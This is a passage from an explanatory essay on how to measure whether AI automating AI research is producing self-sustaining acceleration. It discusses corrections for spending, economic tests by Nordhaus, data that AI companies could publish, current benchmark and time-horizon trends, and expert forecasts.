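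Matching a predicted date to an event is also a poor test. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions a growth model for income per person that put the singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and calls such matches essentially coincidental. A recession doesn't confirm a model that predicts infinite income, and in most years a forecaster could find some event to claim as a match afterwards.

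### Correcting for spending

Rising spending can look very much like feedback. Suppose software efficiency doubles in one year, triples in the next and quadruples in the third. If research effort grew by the same factors, spending could explain all of the acceleration, and progress would slow once spending stopped growing.

To correct for this, Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. They calculate effort as an average of all the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. The shares and growth rates below are invented.

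| Input | Share of research spending | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 30% | 2-fold |
| Computing power for experiments | 60% | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power for AI researchers | 10% | 10-fold |

Averaging the logarithms of these growth rates gives a 3.2-fold rise in effort. If software efficiency tripled in the same year, the return to research is log 3 divided by log 3.2, or 0.95. Leaving out the last row lowers the growth of effort to 2.8-fold and raises the estimated return to 1.07. Since the threshold under full automation is 1, the omission would make a fading loop look like an accelerating one. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the input in that row.

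A company could instead adjust its total research spending for changes in prices. But no existing price index suits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly and salaries don't. Weighting each input by its share of spending is also imperfect, because that share shows how useful the input is only if the company has divided its budget sensibly. Otherwise, it shows only how useful the company believes the input is.

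The calculation assumes that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, so it is least reliable when research effort suddenly speeds up, which is when people would need it most. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, effort that grows by 20% a year eventually makes efficiency grow by 30% a year, a return of 1.5. If the growth of effort suddenly doubled to 40%, efficiency growth would take years to catch up and would be only about 34% after the first year. The measured return would then be 0.84, so a loop strong enough to explode would seem to be fading just when AI was adding the most research effort.

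A company could avoid several of these problems by giving a team a fixed number of people and chips for a year and timing each doubling of efficiency. If the doublings came faster over the year, that would be good evidence of feedback, provided the team didn't use ideas from colleagues with larger budgets. The result might still apply only to models of the size the team could train.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating p repeatedly over a moving window of time. If a system's score went from 100 to 200 while its yearly gain went from 10 to 25, p would be about 1.3. Researchers would then use statistical tests to look for dates when p changed, and divide the record into periods at those dates. To claim a singularity, they would have to find a period in which p was above 1 and no physical limit, such as memory or electrical power, was holding growth back.

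This method would help with the problem Garfinkel found in the historical record, where a single jump in growth can look like thousands of years of acceleration. But each window contains less data than the whole record, so measurement errors matter even more.

### Could technology give warning of a tipping point?

Ecologists can sometimes tell that an ecosystem is close to collapse because it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. For example, a lake that is about to turn permanently murky may take longer than a healthy one to clear after storms stir up the mud.

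On the Hear This Idea podcast, Sandberg compared this to moving a microphone near a loudspeaker, where changes in the sound can hint that feedback is about to start. But he said that "we don't know how to do this well for technology", or for science. He added that one can argue that science is speeding up or stagnating, depending on which data one chooses.

The method might not transfer to technology, partly because technology has no resting state to return to, only a usual rate of growth. In Jones's equation, stronger feedback need not slow recovery. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and the numbers of researchers and chips each grow by 10% a year. Without help from AI, p is 0.5 and software efficiency settles at growth of 10% a year. If AI accounts for 80% of research effort, p is 0.9 and growth settles at 50%. In both cases, growth takes about 14 years to get halfway back to its usual rate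 after a disturbance. With stronger feedback, recovery takes more doublings of software efficiency, but the doublings come faster, and the two effects cancel out.

So in this model the loop can come much closer to the threshold without recovering more slowly. Even if recovery did slow down, researchers would need decades of data to notice, because recovery takes 14 years. AI could go from doing little of the research to doing most of it in far less time.

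### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for warning signs in economic statistics instead. He asked whether information technology was replacing other inputs well enough to set off very rapid growth.

Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. The number of workers stays constant, machines improve by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information technology is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

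This happens because, when the elasticity is above 1, an input that becomes cheap and plentiful earns a growing share of income. If capital starts with a third of income, its share rises to 44% when effective capital per worker grows 10-fold, and to 67% when it grows 1,000-fold. A 10% improvement in machines adds about 3.3% to output at the start, but 6.7% once capital earns two-thirds of income.

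With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tenfold rise would instead cut capital's share to about 5%, because the scarce workers would become more valuable. A rising capital share is therefore some evidence against the weak links that Charles Jones describes, but the share also rises if companies face less competition and can charge more.

Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* goes through several of the tests.

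| Sign of an approaching singularity | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Investment goods get cheaper at an accelerating rate, relative to wages | No |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Yes, but the rise is modest |

According to Hanson, the data contradict four of Nordhaus's six predictions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports Nordhaus's estimate that 20% annual economic growth is at least a century away.

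That conclusion extrapolates from old data. Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015, before today's language models appeared. His tests would also be slow to detect an acceleration that began inside AI companies. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles its output in a year adds only one percentage point to growth, which an ordinary recession could hide. The tests are better suited to showing whether an acceleration has spread to the wider economy.

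More recent evidence still shows that AI has had little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Both gains amount to less than half a percentage point a year, far below explosive growth.

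Executives may not notice small gains, though, and output statistics leave out some of the benefits. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The study found that users gain substantially more from chatbots than the companies earn from them.

### What AI companies could publish

Companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions sooner. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and share. The most important ones are below.

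| Measurement | What it would help to show | Public data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train new models | How fast software improves without more hardware | Uncertain for models since 2024 |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether small experiments are a good guide to large models | A few estimates |
| Research spending on people, experiments and AI researchers | How much of the progress extra spending explains | Partial, with nothing on AI researchers |
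| Randomised trials of more capable models | How much each gain in capability adds to research | Mostly employees' own estimates |
| AI's results on real training problems | Whether AI can do research on its own | Mostly benchmark tests |

They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces, and suggest interviewing researchers about where AI still fails. The interviews could be particularly useful for telling a one-off speed-up from lasting acceleration. If researchers name the same few tasks year after year, such as choosing what to study, those tasks may limit the speed-up.

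Ord adds generation time to the list. He suggests that governments consider requiring leading companies to report how long they take to complete each cycle of the loop, both for the main stage of training and for later training with automatically checked answers. If generation times fell from six months to three and then stayed there, growth could still be fast, but it could no longer accelerate through shorter generations.

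For competition between countries, Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly each side expands its use of AI, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use. He argues that strategists should watch for gaps that stop closing and start widening, rather than wait for AI to reach a particular level. A stable delay of a few months between leader and followers, like the recent one for open-weight models, can be misleading because the gap in capability still widens if growth speeds up. If the delay itself gets longer, followers are finding the leader's technology harder to copy.

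Companies may not publish these figures voluntarily, and they might exaggerate AI's contribution to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that governments should consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to the government and to independent auditors. It finds that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

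### What the measurements show so far

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the broadest current measure. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later update, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So far, this looks more like a one-off speed-up than a continuing acceleration.

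Even the steady rise comes largely from hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If each doubling of computing power adds 4.5 points to the index, hardware alone accounts for 9 or 10 points a year, which leaves about 4 to 6 for better software. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, the index would rise by roughly 18 to 21 points a year instead of 14 or 15. That difference should become visible within a year or two, unless growth in computing power slowed at the same time and offset it.

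These calculations are rough because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much computing power recent models used. AI could also be contributing to research even if the index is steady, if its help is growing just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This "time horizon" at first doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to less than a month of progress at that pace.

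The shorter doubling time is the best evidence of acceleration in any of these measures, but AI models have nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. Its tasks take people 16 hours at most, and METR considers higher estimates unreliable. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. So the test has become least useful just as AI companies have begun to automate much more of their research.

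A time horizon can also rise sharply after a modest gain in reliability. If an AI system has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of work, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 13.5 hours. Cutting the risk to 1% extends that to about 69 hours. Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would only mean that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be unable to learn quickly or have original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with much less computing power.

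Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the feedback. The company says that Claude led about 1% of its AI research and development in early 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be larger if Claude also helped people with the other 74%.

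Other figures from inside companies depend on the measure used. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's engineers. Lines of code probably exaggerate the gain, as the studies of programmers suggested.

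The evidence on research judgement is more direct. In tests comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The tests covered decisions within existing projects, which may be easier than choosing a project. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

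Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution is growing but is probably still below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. A failure to accelerate over the next few years wouldn't prove that the loop is weak, because politics could cut off the supply of chips and slow AI progress even while the technical conditions for acceleration improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

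### What forecasters expect

AI researchers have long thought that human-level AI could rapidly accelerate technological growth, but probably not immediately. In 2022, AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that machine intelligence would make global technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years of human-level machine intelligence and 80% within 30 years. Nobody can check these answers yet, because human-level machine intelligence does not exist.

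Survey respondents' median date for a 50% chance of such AI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT had appeared. Because the forecast moved by 13 years in one year, it is a weak basis for planning.

Forecasts of acceleration itself are more useful. In August 2025, METR published estimates of the chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because an AI system could build its successor without doing so any faster than people would.

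The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, reported longer timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition required AI to outperform almost all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

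Such errors can be large. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

That contest consists of well-defined mathematical problems, the kind of task AI has done best. People who forecast growth have instead overestimated it, for example with fitted curves that predicted infinite output in the late twentieth century. Someone who underestimated AI at mathematics could still be right that the economy will change slowly. Forecasters could learn more from questions that will be answered soon, such as whether Epoch AI's index will rise by more than 20 points in 2027.
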